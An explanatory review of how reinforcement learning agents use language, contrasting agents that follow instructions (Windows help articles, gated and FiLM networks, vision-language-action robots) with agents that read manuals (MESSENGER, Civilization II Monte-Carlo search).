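# Following instructions and reading manuals: two ways for reinforcement learning agents to use language

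## The two kinds of text an agent can be given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent takes an action and gets back an observation and a reward, which is a number and very often zero. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring in more reward. The method has produced strong players of Go and video games, but Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) report in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that training takes millions or billions of interactions with the environment, and that the trained agent often does badly on tasks only slightly different from the ones it trained on.

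Text might save some of that effort. People learning a new game usually have a friend tell them what to do, or they read the rules. Researchers have tried both approaches with agents. An *instruction* is text that states the goal to reach or the actions to take. A *manual* is text that describes the world, and the agent has to work out from it what to do at each moment.

### The problem without text

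Researchers usually write the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The reward function R gives the number the agent receives for a step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

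A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent picks an action a in state s. In most of the work that follows it is a neural network. To learn is to adjust the policy so that the expected value of this sum goes up:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent starts out knowing neither T nor R. It meets them only through their effects.

DoorKey, one of the simple grid worlds in the MiniGrid collection, is a small example. A wall with a door in it divides the grid into two rooms, and the key is in the room where the agent starts. Each state records where the agent is, which way it faces, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Most of T describes ordinary movement, such as a step forward moving the agent one cell unless there is a wall. The action that opens the door, according to *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), has an effect in only one state, where the agent has the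 key and is correctly placed in front of the door. *Rank the Episodes* (2021) gives the reward for reaching the goal as 1 minus a penalty for the time spent. An agent that moves at random therefore has to find the key, open the door and reach the goal by chance before it gets any sign that the first two steps were useful.

MiniGrid also shows the agent only part of the grid. The agent then receives an observation o instead of the full state, and the problem becomes a *partially observed* Markov decision process. The usual remedy is to give the agent a kind of memory. In the scheme Murphy (2024) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps an internal state, updates it with each new observation, and uses it to choose an action. The agent can then use what it saw of the door even after turning away from it. Below, o stands for whatever the agent has observed and kept.

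### Where the text enters

A MiniGrid observation includes a partial view of the grid and a "mission", an instruction that describes the goal in words. Luketina and colleagues allow instructions to specify suitable actions, goal states or a whole desired policy, so an instruction gives information about either the reward function R or the policy. "Go to the red ball" is information about R because it identifies the states that give reward, while "Turn left and pick up the key" is information about the policy. The transition function T is the same in both cases, so the door works the same way whatever the mission is.

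A *dynamics description* is a sentence that gives information about T by describing how things in the environment behave or affect each other. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a cargo robot whose user mentions that the floor is slippery, so anything the robot pushes will slide faster than usual. The remark changes what the robot should do, even though it isn't about where the cargo should go.

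Manuals can also contain *strategy advice*, which recommends a kind of action in a kind of situation. For DoorKey, it might be "find the key before you try the door". Such advice resembles an instruction because it gives partial information about a good policy. But an instruction sets the agent's current task, while advice applies whenever the situation it describes arises, and the agent has to recognize that situation.

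Written side by side, the two policies look almost the same:

π(a | o, g) for an agent with an instruction g

π(a | o, Z) for an agent with a manual Z

An agent that follows instructions has a language-conditioned policy, which maps a state and an instruction to a distribution over actions (*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). For an agent that reads a manual, the text is a set of descriptions, written Z in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021). In both cases, one network takes the text as an extra input.

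A *contextual* Markov decision process can describe both kinds of text. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) defines it as a process in which a context c selects a transition function T^c and a reward function R^c, and the policy is π(a | c, s). A goal instruction belongs to a family of contexts that differ only in R^c. A manual belongs to a family in which T^c varies, and perhaps R^c too. This framework leaves out most of the difficulty. The paper assumes that the agent observes the context in full, and its contexts are quantities such as a friction coefficient. An agent that reads instead receives words about the context and must learn how they relate to it.

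Before 2019, most studies of language in reinforcement learning used text either to give the agent's goal, with the environment's dynamics fixed, or to describe the dynamics, with the goal fixed. Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) drew this distinction in *RTFM*. Their game, Read to Fight Monsters, gives the agent both a goal instruction and a document about the dynamics.

The split between R and T is only a good first approximation. Nguyen and Lee define their manual as a description of both the transition function and the reward function, because its sentences describe which character is an enemy, which is the goal, and how each one moves. It still counts as a manual here because the agent has to work out its route from these facts.

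Papers also use these terms differently. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) treats an instruction as a partial policy, as above, but a "description" as partial information about the reward function. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) calls the document in Read to Fight Monsters "instructions", though most of it is facts about monsters and weapons.

### One screen, two texts

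Luketina and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rooms are full of ladders, ropes, skulls, keys and doors. The game is hard to learn from reward alone. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) ran a standard algorithm on it for 72 hours of play, more than 200 million frames, and the resulting agent consistently scored zero.

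One text for this screen is an instruction. It begins "Go down the ladder and walk right immediately", to avoid falling off a conveyor belt, then directs the agent to a yellow rope and a platform on the right. The other text is a manual with an entry for each object. The entry for the key reads "Opens a door of the same color as the key".

The instruction gives the agent a route, so the agent doesn't need to know why the route is good or what keys are for. But it receives pixels and can only make joystick moves, and at first nothing connects the word "ladder" with a particular patch of the screen. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), who worked on the same game, discuss the command "Jump over the snake" in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The system has to connect "snake" with the right pixels and "jump" with the right action. It also has to fill in steps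 the writer left out, such as walking up to the snake if the agent isn't already near it. Another writer might have written "hop" instead of "jump", or left out the snake and written "Collect the key".

Kaplan and colleagues split the route to the key in the first room into seven instructions, from "Climb down the ladder" to "Get the key". Even with instructions this detailed, the agent still has much to learn. The game gives no reward until the agent reaches the key, and the agent dies if it steps off a platform or touches the skull, so it must learn the timing of each move by trial and error. It must also recognise when one instruction is complete and the next begins, even though "Climb down the ladder" appears twice, for two different ladders.

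The agent with the manual has the same trouble connecting "key", "door" and "color" to the screen. The entry doesn't give a route, mention the ladder or even recommend fetching the key. The agent has to combine the fact about keys with the prospect of reward beyond the door, conclude that the key is worth having, and find a safe way to it and back. But the rule about keys holds in any room with coloured doors, while the route works only for one room and one starting point. The rule even holds in another environment, MiniGrid, where a key can unlock a door of its own colour (*Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, 2019).

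The same manual's entry for skulls combines a description of dynamics with strategy advice. The statement that skulls either roll or bounce describes dynamics, while "you must jump over rolling skulls and walk under bouncing skulls" is strategy advice. The advice saves the agent some planning, but to follow it, the agent must be able to tell the two varieties apart by watching them move.

*Grounding* is learning which things, events or actions in the environment the words refer to. Both kinds of agent have to do it, and experimenters can make it easy or hard. Hanjie and colleagues made it hard by showing each entity (an object or character in the environment) as an arbitrary symbol. Their manuals might mention an "aircraft" or a "flying machine", and the agent could learn which symbol was meant only from the rewards it received while playing.

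*Filtering* means picking out the part of the text or observation that matters for the next decision. An agent on its way down the ladder can ignore most of the screen. If it has a manual, it also has to ignore most of the text, because the entry for the key doesn't help when a skull is rolling towards the agent. Zhong and colleagues built their model to filter in both directions, using the text to select what matters on the screen and the screen to select what matters in the text. Zhang and colleagues add that the relevant sentence changes as the game goes on, so the agent has reason to select a sentence again every few steps.

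### When the agent needs the text

Luketina and colleagues divide the field differently. In *language-conditional* reinforcement learning, text is part of the task. In *language-assisted* reinforcement learning, the agent could solve the task without the text, but the text can help it learn. They classify the ladder instruction as language-conditional and the entries for key and skull as language-assisted. Despite these examples, "language-conditional" is not another term for instructions, nor "language-assisted" for manuals, and Luketina and colleagues note that their two categories can overlap.

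An instruction can help an agent learn without defining its goal. Goyal and colleagues used instructions for *Montezuma's Revenge* only to generate small extra rewards when the agent's actions seemed to fit the words. The game's own reward still defined the goal, and they proved that a policy that is optimal under that reward remains optimal with the extra rewards added. Agents without any text also learned, but more slowly. After 500,000 training steps, they had completed an average of 903 successful episodes, compared with 1,529 for agents with the language reward.

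Hanjie and colleagues describe earlier manuals as optional for the agent, and they built a game, MESSENGER, in which the agent needs the manual. The agent must collect a message from one entity and bring it to another while avoiding an enemy. These roles change from game to game, so two games can look identical on the screen but differ in which entity has which role.

Suppose the plane carries the message and the ship is the enemy in half of the games, the roles are reversed in the other half, and the screen looks the same in both. An agent that ignores the text must then go to the plane first with the same probability, p, in both halves. It makes the right first move in ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ of all games, whatever p is. It cannot find out which is the enemy by trying, because contact with an enemy ends the game.

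Hanjie and colleagues tested one model that averaged all the manual's sentences together, so it could not match a sentence to an entity. On the easiest stage, it won 90% of its training games but only about 7% of held-out games, which had role assignments that never occurred in training. Random moves achieve roughly the same result. The model had memorized the training games. The full model, which looks up the relevant sentence for each entity, won 85% of the same held-out games.

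Whether an agent needs a text depends less on the kind of text than on what changes from one game to the next. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the rule about keys never changes, so an agent can in principle discover it, and the manual just saves time. If each new game changed which key opened which door, and a wrong try were fatal, the agent would need a manual entry matching keys to doors. If a wrong try were not fatal, the agent could try every key in turn, and the manual would again just save time. Likewise, an agent needs instructions when its goal changes with every mission, but not when its goal stays the same.

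The two approaches differ on how much of the reasoning the writer should do for the agent, and on how much of what the agent learns will still apply when the goal or rules change. They also differ on how much irrelevant text an agent can handle, and on what it takes to show that a successful agent used its text at all.

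## Agents that follow instructions

The main attraction of instructions is that the person who wants something can set the goal in a sentence. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of telling a humanoid robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The user doesn't have to explain how shelves and watering cans work, and can ask for something else a minute later without anyone rewriting the reward function.

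Instructions also suit the learning algorithm. Someone can usually check whether the agent did what the user wanted, here by looking in the bin, and that check can supply the reward in training. "Click" and "Run" also each correspond to part of something the agent can do immediately, so an agent that guesses their meaning finds out within a few steps whether it guessed well. An agent with a manual has to turn a fact about keys into a plan, and then the plan into a move. If it fails, the reward doesn't show whether it misread the fact or planned badly.

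### Learning to carry out help articles

*Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) trained an agent to follow the instructions in Microsoft's help articles for Windows 2000, such as one on removing a temporary folder. Earlier systems of this kind mostly learned from examples in which a person had written down the correct action for each piece of text, but this agent could learn from reward alone. It tested its interpretations of an article by acting on them in a real copy of Windows, running in a virtual machine that the researchers could reset.

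Each action has three parts: a command (left-click, right-click, double-click or type), the object or text that the command applies to, and the words of the article that the action corresponds to. There is also a null command for words that describe no action.

The state is a tuple (E, d, j, W). E is the environment, meaning the currently visible windows, menus and buttons, with their labels and positions. d is the article, j is the number of the sentence the agent has reached, and W is the set of words in that sentence that earlier actions have used. Together, j and W record the agent's place in the article. Suppose a sentence is "click Start, then click Run". After the agent has clicked Start, the words "click Start" are in W, so the next action must come from the remaining words. When no words remain, j goes up by one.

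The policy is log-linear:

p(a | s; θ) = exp(θ·φ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ·φ(s, a′))

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features describing action a in state s, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. The agent multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and turns the totals for all possible actions into probabilities. The researchers wrote the feature types by hand. In Windows there were 4,438 features. Some record whether an object is visible or has the input focus. One measures how closely a word in the sentence resembles the object's label. Many others pair a word with a command, so that the agent can learn to associate the word "type" with the typing command.

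Training adjusts θ to increase the expected reward of a whole history h, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at an article. The probability of a history is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

p(h | θ) = Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the first kind contains θ. When one takes the logarithm and differentiates, the environment's responses drop out, and the agent never has to estimate how Windows reacts to a click. It just clicks and sees what happens. The resulting update, after one sampled history, is

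θ ← θ + r(h) · Σₜ [ φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₐ′ p(a′ | sₜ; θ) φ(sₜ, a′) ]

The term in brackets is the features of the action the agent took, minus the average features of all the actions it could have taken, with each action weighted by its probability.

A made-up case with one feature shows the effect. The sentence contains "Run", and the agent can click either *Run...* or *Help*. The feature is 1 if a word in the sentence matches the object's label and 0 otherwise, and its weight starts at 0, so each click has probability ½. If the agent clicks *Run...* and receives a reward of 1, the weight changes by 1 × (1 − ½) = ½. If it clicks *Help* and receives −1, the weight changes by −1 × (0 − ½), which is also ½. Either way, the probability of clicking *Run...* rises to about 62%. Because the same weight applies to every label in every article, the agent also becomes more likely to click *Tools* when it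 reads "Tools".

The reward r(h) multiplies the sum over the whole history, so a pointless click in a successful attempt gets the same credit as a necessary one. The agent needs many attempts to average this out. Branavan and colleagues got more training examples from each attempt by also treating its later parts as separate histories, each with its own reward.

The researchers considered it too hard to verify automatically whether the article's procedure had worked, so they based the reward on a rougher check. When the agent moves on to a new sentence, at least one word in it should match something on the screen. If the sentence mentions "Run" and nothing on the screen has a similar label, the agent probably misread an earlier sentence, and the history gets a reward of −1. Otherwise the reward is positive, increasing with the share of words that the agent has tied to real commands and decreasing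 with the number of actions. A wrong click can still pass the check if the next screen happens to contain a matching word. The claim that success is easy to check therefore needs some qualification, because a person could check it but a program could only check something that tends to accompany it.

The second test was Crossblock, a puzzle game in which the player clears a grid of squares by drawing lines that must each cross an exact number of squares. Players had posted tutorials with complete solutions. Success was easy to check, and the agent received a reward of −1 if it reached a position where it couldn't finish the puzzle. The hard part was the language, because a single tutorial sentence described about six moves, with phrases like "the bottom four from the second column from the left".

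Branavan and colleagues used 128 Windows articles (70 for training, 18 for development and 40 for testing) and 50 puzzles (40 for training and 10 for testing, with results averaged over five splits). For comparison, they also trained agents on sequences of correct actions that people had written out for all or some of the training texts.

| Training signal | Windows actions correct | Windows articles fully correct | Puzzles solved |
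|---|---|---|---|
| None (random baseline) | 13% | 0 of 40 | 11% |
| Environment reward only | 65% | 15 of 40 | 45% |
| Some texts annotated, reward for the rest | 72% | 19 of 40 | 52% |
| All texts annotated | 76% | 21 of 40 | 63% |

The agent trained on environment reward did impressively well, given that it had about 27 possible actions at each step in Windows and had never been shown a correct one. Annotating 20 of the 70 training articles removed most of the gap to full supervision. The agent got a smaller share of whole articles right than of individual actions, because an average article needs ten actions and one mistake can spoil the rest. Its mistakes must have clustered in some of the articles, since an agent with an independent 65% chance of getting each action right would complete only about 1% of ten-action articles.

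The agent sometimes misread the instructions even when it acted correctly. In the articles it completed, it matched 82% of the words to the right actions, compared with 99% for the agent trained with full annotation.

Branavan and colleagues also trained an agent on the puzzles without the text. It solved 34%, compared with 45% for the agent with the tutorials. Each split had ten test puzzles, so the difference is about one puzzle per split, which seems small given that the tutorials contained the whole solution. But every Crossblock puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid, so an agent can learn a good deal about the game from reward. The same experiment would make little sense in Windows, where an agent without the article couldn't know whether to delete a folder or change a security setting.

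### One network for the text and the image

The Windows agent received a list of objects with their labels, but a robot's camera or a video game that shows only pixels doesn't provide one. From about 2017, researchers replaced the hand-written features with neural networks that took in the instruction and the image together and learned their own features.

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in simulated rooms and gave it short instructions to pick up a particular object. One network turned the image into a vector, another did the same for the instruction, and the agent chose its movements from the two vectors joined end to end. With reward alone, it learned nothing even after millions of attempts. It began to learn when the researchers added prediction tasks, such as predicting what it would see next and which words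 matched its current view. An agent that starts with random weights rarely picks up the right object except by chance, so the reward carries almost no information about what the words mean.

When the instruction and image vectors are joined end to end, the network's later layers must learn how the words relate to the image. Chaplot, Sathyendra and colleagues (2018), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, built that relation into the network. An image network produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, each a grid of numbers showing where in the image some feature occurs. Their agent used the instruction to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each channel, then multiplied the channel by that number. In a 3D environment based on the game *Doom*, this worked better than joining the vectors.

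Perez, Strub and colleagues (2018), in *FiLM*, used a slightly more general operation, which they had developed for answering questions about pictures. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. For channel c, with value F at some place in the image, it computes

FiLM(F_c) = γ_c · F_c + β_c

where a small network computes γ_c and β_c from the text. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) The gate of Chaplot and colleagues is the special case in which β is 0 and γ lies between 0 and 1.

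Suppose one channel responds to red and another to blue, although real channels are rarely this cleanly separated. The scene contains a red ball, a blue ball and a brown door, with values (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0.4, 0) in the two channels. The text network computes γ = (1.5, 0) and β = (−0.9, 0) from the instruction "go to the red ball". The red channel now has the value 1.5 × 2 − 0.9 = 2.1 at the red ball, −0.3 at the door and −0.9 at the blue ball. The blue channel is 0 everywhere. The next step in such a network typically sets negative values to 0, which leaves only the red ball. The instruction "go to the blue ball" would give γ = (0, 1.5) and β = (0, −0.9), and only the blue ball would remain. In either case the later layers only have to steer the agent towards the remaining object, so practice with red balls also helps with blue ones.

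A FiLM layer applies the same γ and β everywhere in the image, so it can pick out red things, but can pick out the thing on the left only if some channel already carries position information. The text also affects the image but not the reverse. This is enough for one short instruction, but Zhong and colleagues later added the reverse direction for their manual-reading agent and called the layer FiLM².

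### Rewards learned from examples

All these agents needed a reward for every instruction. For "go to the red ball", a programmer can write a test for success in a few lines of code. A test is harder to write for an instruction to arrange blocks in a certain pattern, because many different arrangements would satisfy it. Each new kind of goal also needs a new test.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, had the agent's reward come from a second network, D. The researchers supplied pairs consisting of an instruction and a state that satisfies it, without any record of how to get there. D takes an instruction c and a state s, and estimates the probability that s is a goal state for c. The agent then receives

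r = 1 if D(c, s) > ½, and r = 0 otherwise.

D learns at the same time as the agent. Its positive examples are the supplied pairs, and its negative examples are states that the agent has reached while trying to follow the instruction. Early in training, the agent nearly always fails, so most of the negatives are labeled correctly. As the agent improves, some of them are successes, which D would learn to reject. The method therefore leaves out the negatives that D rates most highly, on the assumption that many of them are real goal states. The continuing supply of negatives also helps prevent the agent from exploiting D's mistakes, because a state that D wrongly accepts soon appears among the negatives once the agent finds it.

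In a simple grid world, the agent learned to follow commands about moving and arranging blocks this way. D also gave accurate rewards for some instructions that were not in the examples. People still had to supply the goal states, but no longer had to write a test for each instruction or show the agent what to do.

### Instructions as a list of subtasks

Kaplan and colleagues wrote seven instructions for the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, breaking a long task into short ones. Two methods from 2017 did this more generally.

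In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) gave the agent a "sketch" of each task, a sequence of subtask names. In their crafting game, the sketch for making planks is to get wood and then use the workbench, and the sketch for making sticks is to get wood and then use the toolshed. Each name has its own small policy, and both tasks use the same policy for getting wood. The agent receives a reward only for finishing the whole task, and it isn't told what "get wood" means or when it has done it. But the shared policy runs at the start of both tasks and can earn reward in both only if it does something useful for each, which pushes it towards fetching wood. The method uses the names only as labels, so the agent would learn equally well if they were numbers.

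That is also its weakness, since an agent with one policy per label can do nothing with a new label. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent whose subtasks each combine an action and an object. The agent was trained to represent subtasks so that changing the object alters the representation in the same way whatever the action. It could then carry out combinations it had never practised. A second, higher-level policy read the list of instructions and kept a pointer to the current one. This pointer plays the same part as the sentence number j in the Windows agent, except that the network had to learn when to advance it. The agent could follow much longer lists than those it had trained on.

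### Robots that learn by imitation

In 2025 and 2026, the main use of instruction-following policies is in robots. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and continues its training so that it produces robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review 89 works on these models and their relatives. They write the policy as

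π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ)

where Iₜ stands for the camera images, ℓₜ for the instruction and qₜ for the positions of the robot's joints. The output Aₜ is a "chunk" of several future actions. This is still a policy that takes an instruction as an extra input, but the network arrives with some idea of what a watering can looks like. The agent of Hermann and colleagues had to learn such things from scratch.

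The larger change is in the training. Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, someone labels the recording with an instruction, and the network learns to predict the recorded movements. The objective, as *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives it, is to maximise the average over the recordings of

log π(aₜ:ₜ₊H | oₜ, ℓₜ)

which is the log-probability of the next H recorded actions, given the observation and the instruction. No reward appears in this formula.

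Branavan and colleagues had already noted that imitation can be a special case of learning from reward. If a person has written out the correct actions for an article, and the reward is 1 for reproducing them exactly and 0 for anything else, then the expected reward is the probability that the policy produces the correct sequence. Increasing the reward then means imitating the annotator. So in the table above, the last row, with 76% of Windows actions correct, shows the result of imitation, and the row with 65% shows the result of learning from environment reward. Imitation did better there wherever people had provided the annotations. Robot researchers have made a similar choice to use imitation, on a far larger scale. Learning from reward has an extra drawback for them, because robots break things when they learn by trial and error.

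Instructions make this kind of data fairly easy to collect, because anyone who watches a recording can write down the instruction it fulfils. The amounts have grown quickly. Kadam and Parsa report about 130,000 recorded episodes for RT-1, an early language-conditioned robot policy from Google; 970,000 for the open model OpenVLA; and about 10,000 hours for Physical Intelligence's π₀. In July 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) passed 100,000 hours. Its first training stage paired recordings with descriptions of state transitions. The second paired about 10,000 hours of recordings with commands of the sort people give to robots, partly to get the model used to them.

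Imitation has two well-known weaknesses. First, a small error takes the robot into a position that no demonstrator was in, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so the errors compound. According to Kadam and Parsa, predicting actions in chunks reduces this compounding. Second, training a policy to copy people does little to make it better than they are. *RL Token* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a natural way past this limit, since a robot that practises can find faster or more reliable movements that nobody demonstrated.

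Some developers now add this practice after imitation. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. The policy then learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, with each action labeled by how much better or worse than expected it turned out. On the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the robot finished in a given time and cut failures by about half. Supervised fine-tuning on the target robot, also a form of imitation, remains the default.

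Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, get some of the same benefit while still training by imitation. Physical Intelligence trained this model on both good and failed attempts, with each recording labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the points where the robot made a mistake. Without the labels, a model that imitated these recordings would learn to fail some of the time. With them, it learns what good and bad attempts look like, and at run time the user can ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

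The rest of the π0.7 prompt supplies details that an ordinary instruction leaves out. The overall task might be "clean the kitchen", and a separate high-level policy breaks it into subtasks such as "open the fridge door", much as in the work of Oh and colleagues. These subtasks still don't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so another network generates pictures of what the cameras should see a few moments later, and the policy receives these along with the text.

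Kadam and Parsa report that an improved fine-tuning recipe raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for robot arms. However, in *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a 0% success rate for OpenVLA on a version of LIBERO with swapped object positions or changed instructions. π0.7 can operate an espresso machine and peel vegetables without extra training for those tasks. It also folded a t-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry recordings, and did as well as expert human operators steering that robot on their first attempts.

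Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's latest VLA on November 10, 2026 as the company's most capable. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rates increased by between 30% and 100% over earlier models. Some individual tasks improved much more. According to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

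The model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line required. It succeeded 96% of the time. A separate reasoning model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so this system also divides the work between a planner and a policy for subtasks. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took. The 96% success rate is good evidence of dexterity and reliability in a real factory, but weaker evidence of the ability to follow language, because the robot repeated one job, which a policy could do well without distinguishing many instructions.

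### When the rules change

Researchers who build manual-reading agents object that an instruction contains no information about a world whose rules have changed. In MESSENGER, an instruction to take the message to its destination would be the same in every game, so it would not help the agent find out which entity has the message.

A more detailed instruction would solve this, such as one that tells the agent to go to the plane first and avoid the ship. But then the writer has to read the manual for the agent, and do so again for every new game. π0.7 offers a real example. A person can talk it through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that is new to it, one step at a time. This works, and the developers can then train the high-level policy on the coaching so that the robot can do the task alone. But the coach has to know how air fryers work. A coach who is wrong about the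 appliance passes the mistake on to the robot, which may then do worse than if it had followed its own plan.

The help articles have the same problem. Each was written for Windows 2000 as it was at the time. If an update moved *Run...* to a different menu, the agent would reach a sentence with no match on the screen, and in training it would receive −1. The penalty would indicate that something was wrong, but the article would not help the agent find the new menu.

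The goal stays the same when the rules change. Bahdanau and colleagues altered how their grid world worked after training, and kept D, the network that classifies whether a state satisfies an instruction. D still correctly identified which arrangements of blocks counted as success, so the agent could adapt without new examples from people, though it had to learn the new rules by trial and error.

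## Agents that take strategy from a manual

Someone who coaches a robot through using an air fryer has to work out every step first, but air fryers come with manuals, and so do many games. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) built an agent that learns to play the strategy game *Civilization II* with access to its official manual. Branavan and Barzilay had earlier worked on the agent that followed Windows help articles, and they regard learning from a manual as a fundamentally different problem.

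Programs that play complex games well have usually relied on knowledge that someone put in by hand, such as rules of thumb for choosing moves. Human players get much of this knowledge from manuals and guides, which already exist. The *Civilization II* manual, for example, advises players to build a city on plains or grassland with a river running through it. An agent learning from play alone could discover this only by founding cities in a great many places and seeing how each game turned out.

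A help article lists the actions to take, in order, but manuals "don't tell you how to win", as Barzilay says in MIT News' *Computer learns language by playing games*. The manual has no advice for many positions, and where it does give advice, it may describe several strategies, "each contingent on specific game states". Branavan and colleagues conclude that an agent can't translate such text directly into a policy.

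The agent learns its policy by playing, and uses the text only to influence which actions it chooses. If no sentence helps, it can still rely on what it has learned from the game. If it misreads a sentence, it can use the game score to correct the mistake.

### Practice games before every move

In *Civilization II*, players found cities, develop technologies and build armies, and they win by conquering the world or sending a spaceship to another world. In the experiments, a player controlled about 18 units on average, with about 15 possible actions each, giving roughly 10²¹ combinations per turn. Branavan and colleagues had the agent choose for each unit separately, as if the other units' choices made no difference. That leaves about 270 options to evaluate per turn, but the agent can't learn plans that need several units to cooperate.

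The agent decides by Monte-Carlo search, which estimates how good an action is by playing simulated games and averaging the results. On each turn, it copies the current position into a simulator and plays on for 20 steps against the game's built-in computer opponent. One such simulated game is called a roll-out. At the end of it, the agent computes

R = (its own game score) / (the opponent's game score)

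The game score is only a rough sign of who is winning, but it is available at any point, and playing every roll-out to the end would take far too long. After 500 roll-outs, the agent averages R for each action it tried at the start of a roll-out, and in the real game it takes the action with the highest average.

Random play would make poor roll-outs, so the agent also learns an action-value function Q(s, a), which predicts the R that will follow if it takes action a in state s. During a roll-out, it usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally a random one. Each roll-out improves Q, which makes the next roll-outs more informative.

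After each turn of the real game, the agent discards Q and starts again from zero. Branavan and colleagues found no benefit in keeping Q between turns, possibly because the game changes so much, for instance when a new technology arrives. The weights that connect words to the game are part of Q, so the agent also relearns the language on every turn. The Windows agent, by contrast, kept its weights from one article to the next.

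This approach needs a simulator that can start from any position, which few tasks outside games have. Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, can save and reload, so the agent could practise each move hundreds of times before making it.

### From a sentence to an action

The manual has 2,083 sentences, and most of them are irrelevant to any particular decision. For each action it considers, the agent selects one sentence, with probability

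p(y = yᵢ | s, a, d) ∝ exp(u · φ(yᵢ, s, a, d))

Here d is the manual and yᵢ is its i-th sentence. The formula has the same form as the Windows agent's policy, with weights u and features φ that combine the sentence, state and action. The sign ∝ means that the formula omits the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some features pair a word with a type of unit or action. Another feature counts how many words in the sentence match the game's own labels for the unit, its surroundings or the action.

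The agent then labels each word of the chosen sentence as describing an action, describing a state, or being background:

p(z | y, q) = Πⱼ p(eⱼ | j, y, q), with p(eⱼ | j, y, q) ∝ exp(v · ψ(eⱼ, j, y, q))

Here eⱼ is the label of the j-th word, z is the labelling of the whole sentence, and q is a standard parser's analysis of which words depend grammatically on which others. Again, ψ denotes the features and v the weights. The features include the word, its part of speech and the word it depends on.

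Finally, the agent computes the value of the action from the game and the labelled sentence together:

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a, yᵢ, zᵢ)

The three parts form a single neural network with about 473,000 features in total, and the choice of sentence and the labels are its hidden layers. The agent learns only from R, without being told which sentence is relevant or which words describe actions.

Branavan and colleagues illustrate this with a settlers unit that stands on plains near a city and can either irrigate the land or build a new city. The chosen sentence is "Use settlers to irrigate land near your city". The agent has labelled "irrigate" and "settler" as action words, and "land", "near" and "city" as state words. These are some of the features that equal 1 for each action:

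| When the agent considers *irrigate* | When it considers *build-city* |
|---|---|
| action is irrigate, action word "irrigate" | action is build-city, action word "irrigate" |
| action is irrigate, state word "land" | action is build-city, state word "land" |
| action is irrigate, terrain is plains | action is build-city, terrain is plains |
| action is irrigate, unit is settlers | action is build-city, unit is settlers |
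| state word "city", a city is near | state word "city", a city is near |

To learn, the agent adjusts its weights, written θ for all of them together, to reduce the squared difference between prediction and result:

Δθ = −(α/2) ∇(R − Q)² = α (R − Q) ∇Q

where α is the learning rate. For the last layer, ∇Q is simply f, so

w ← w + α (R − Q) f

(The article prints the updates for the separate layers with Q − R instead, which would make the predictions worse. The derivation gives R − Q.)

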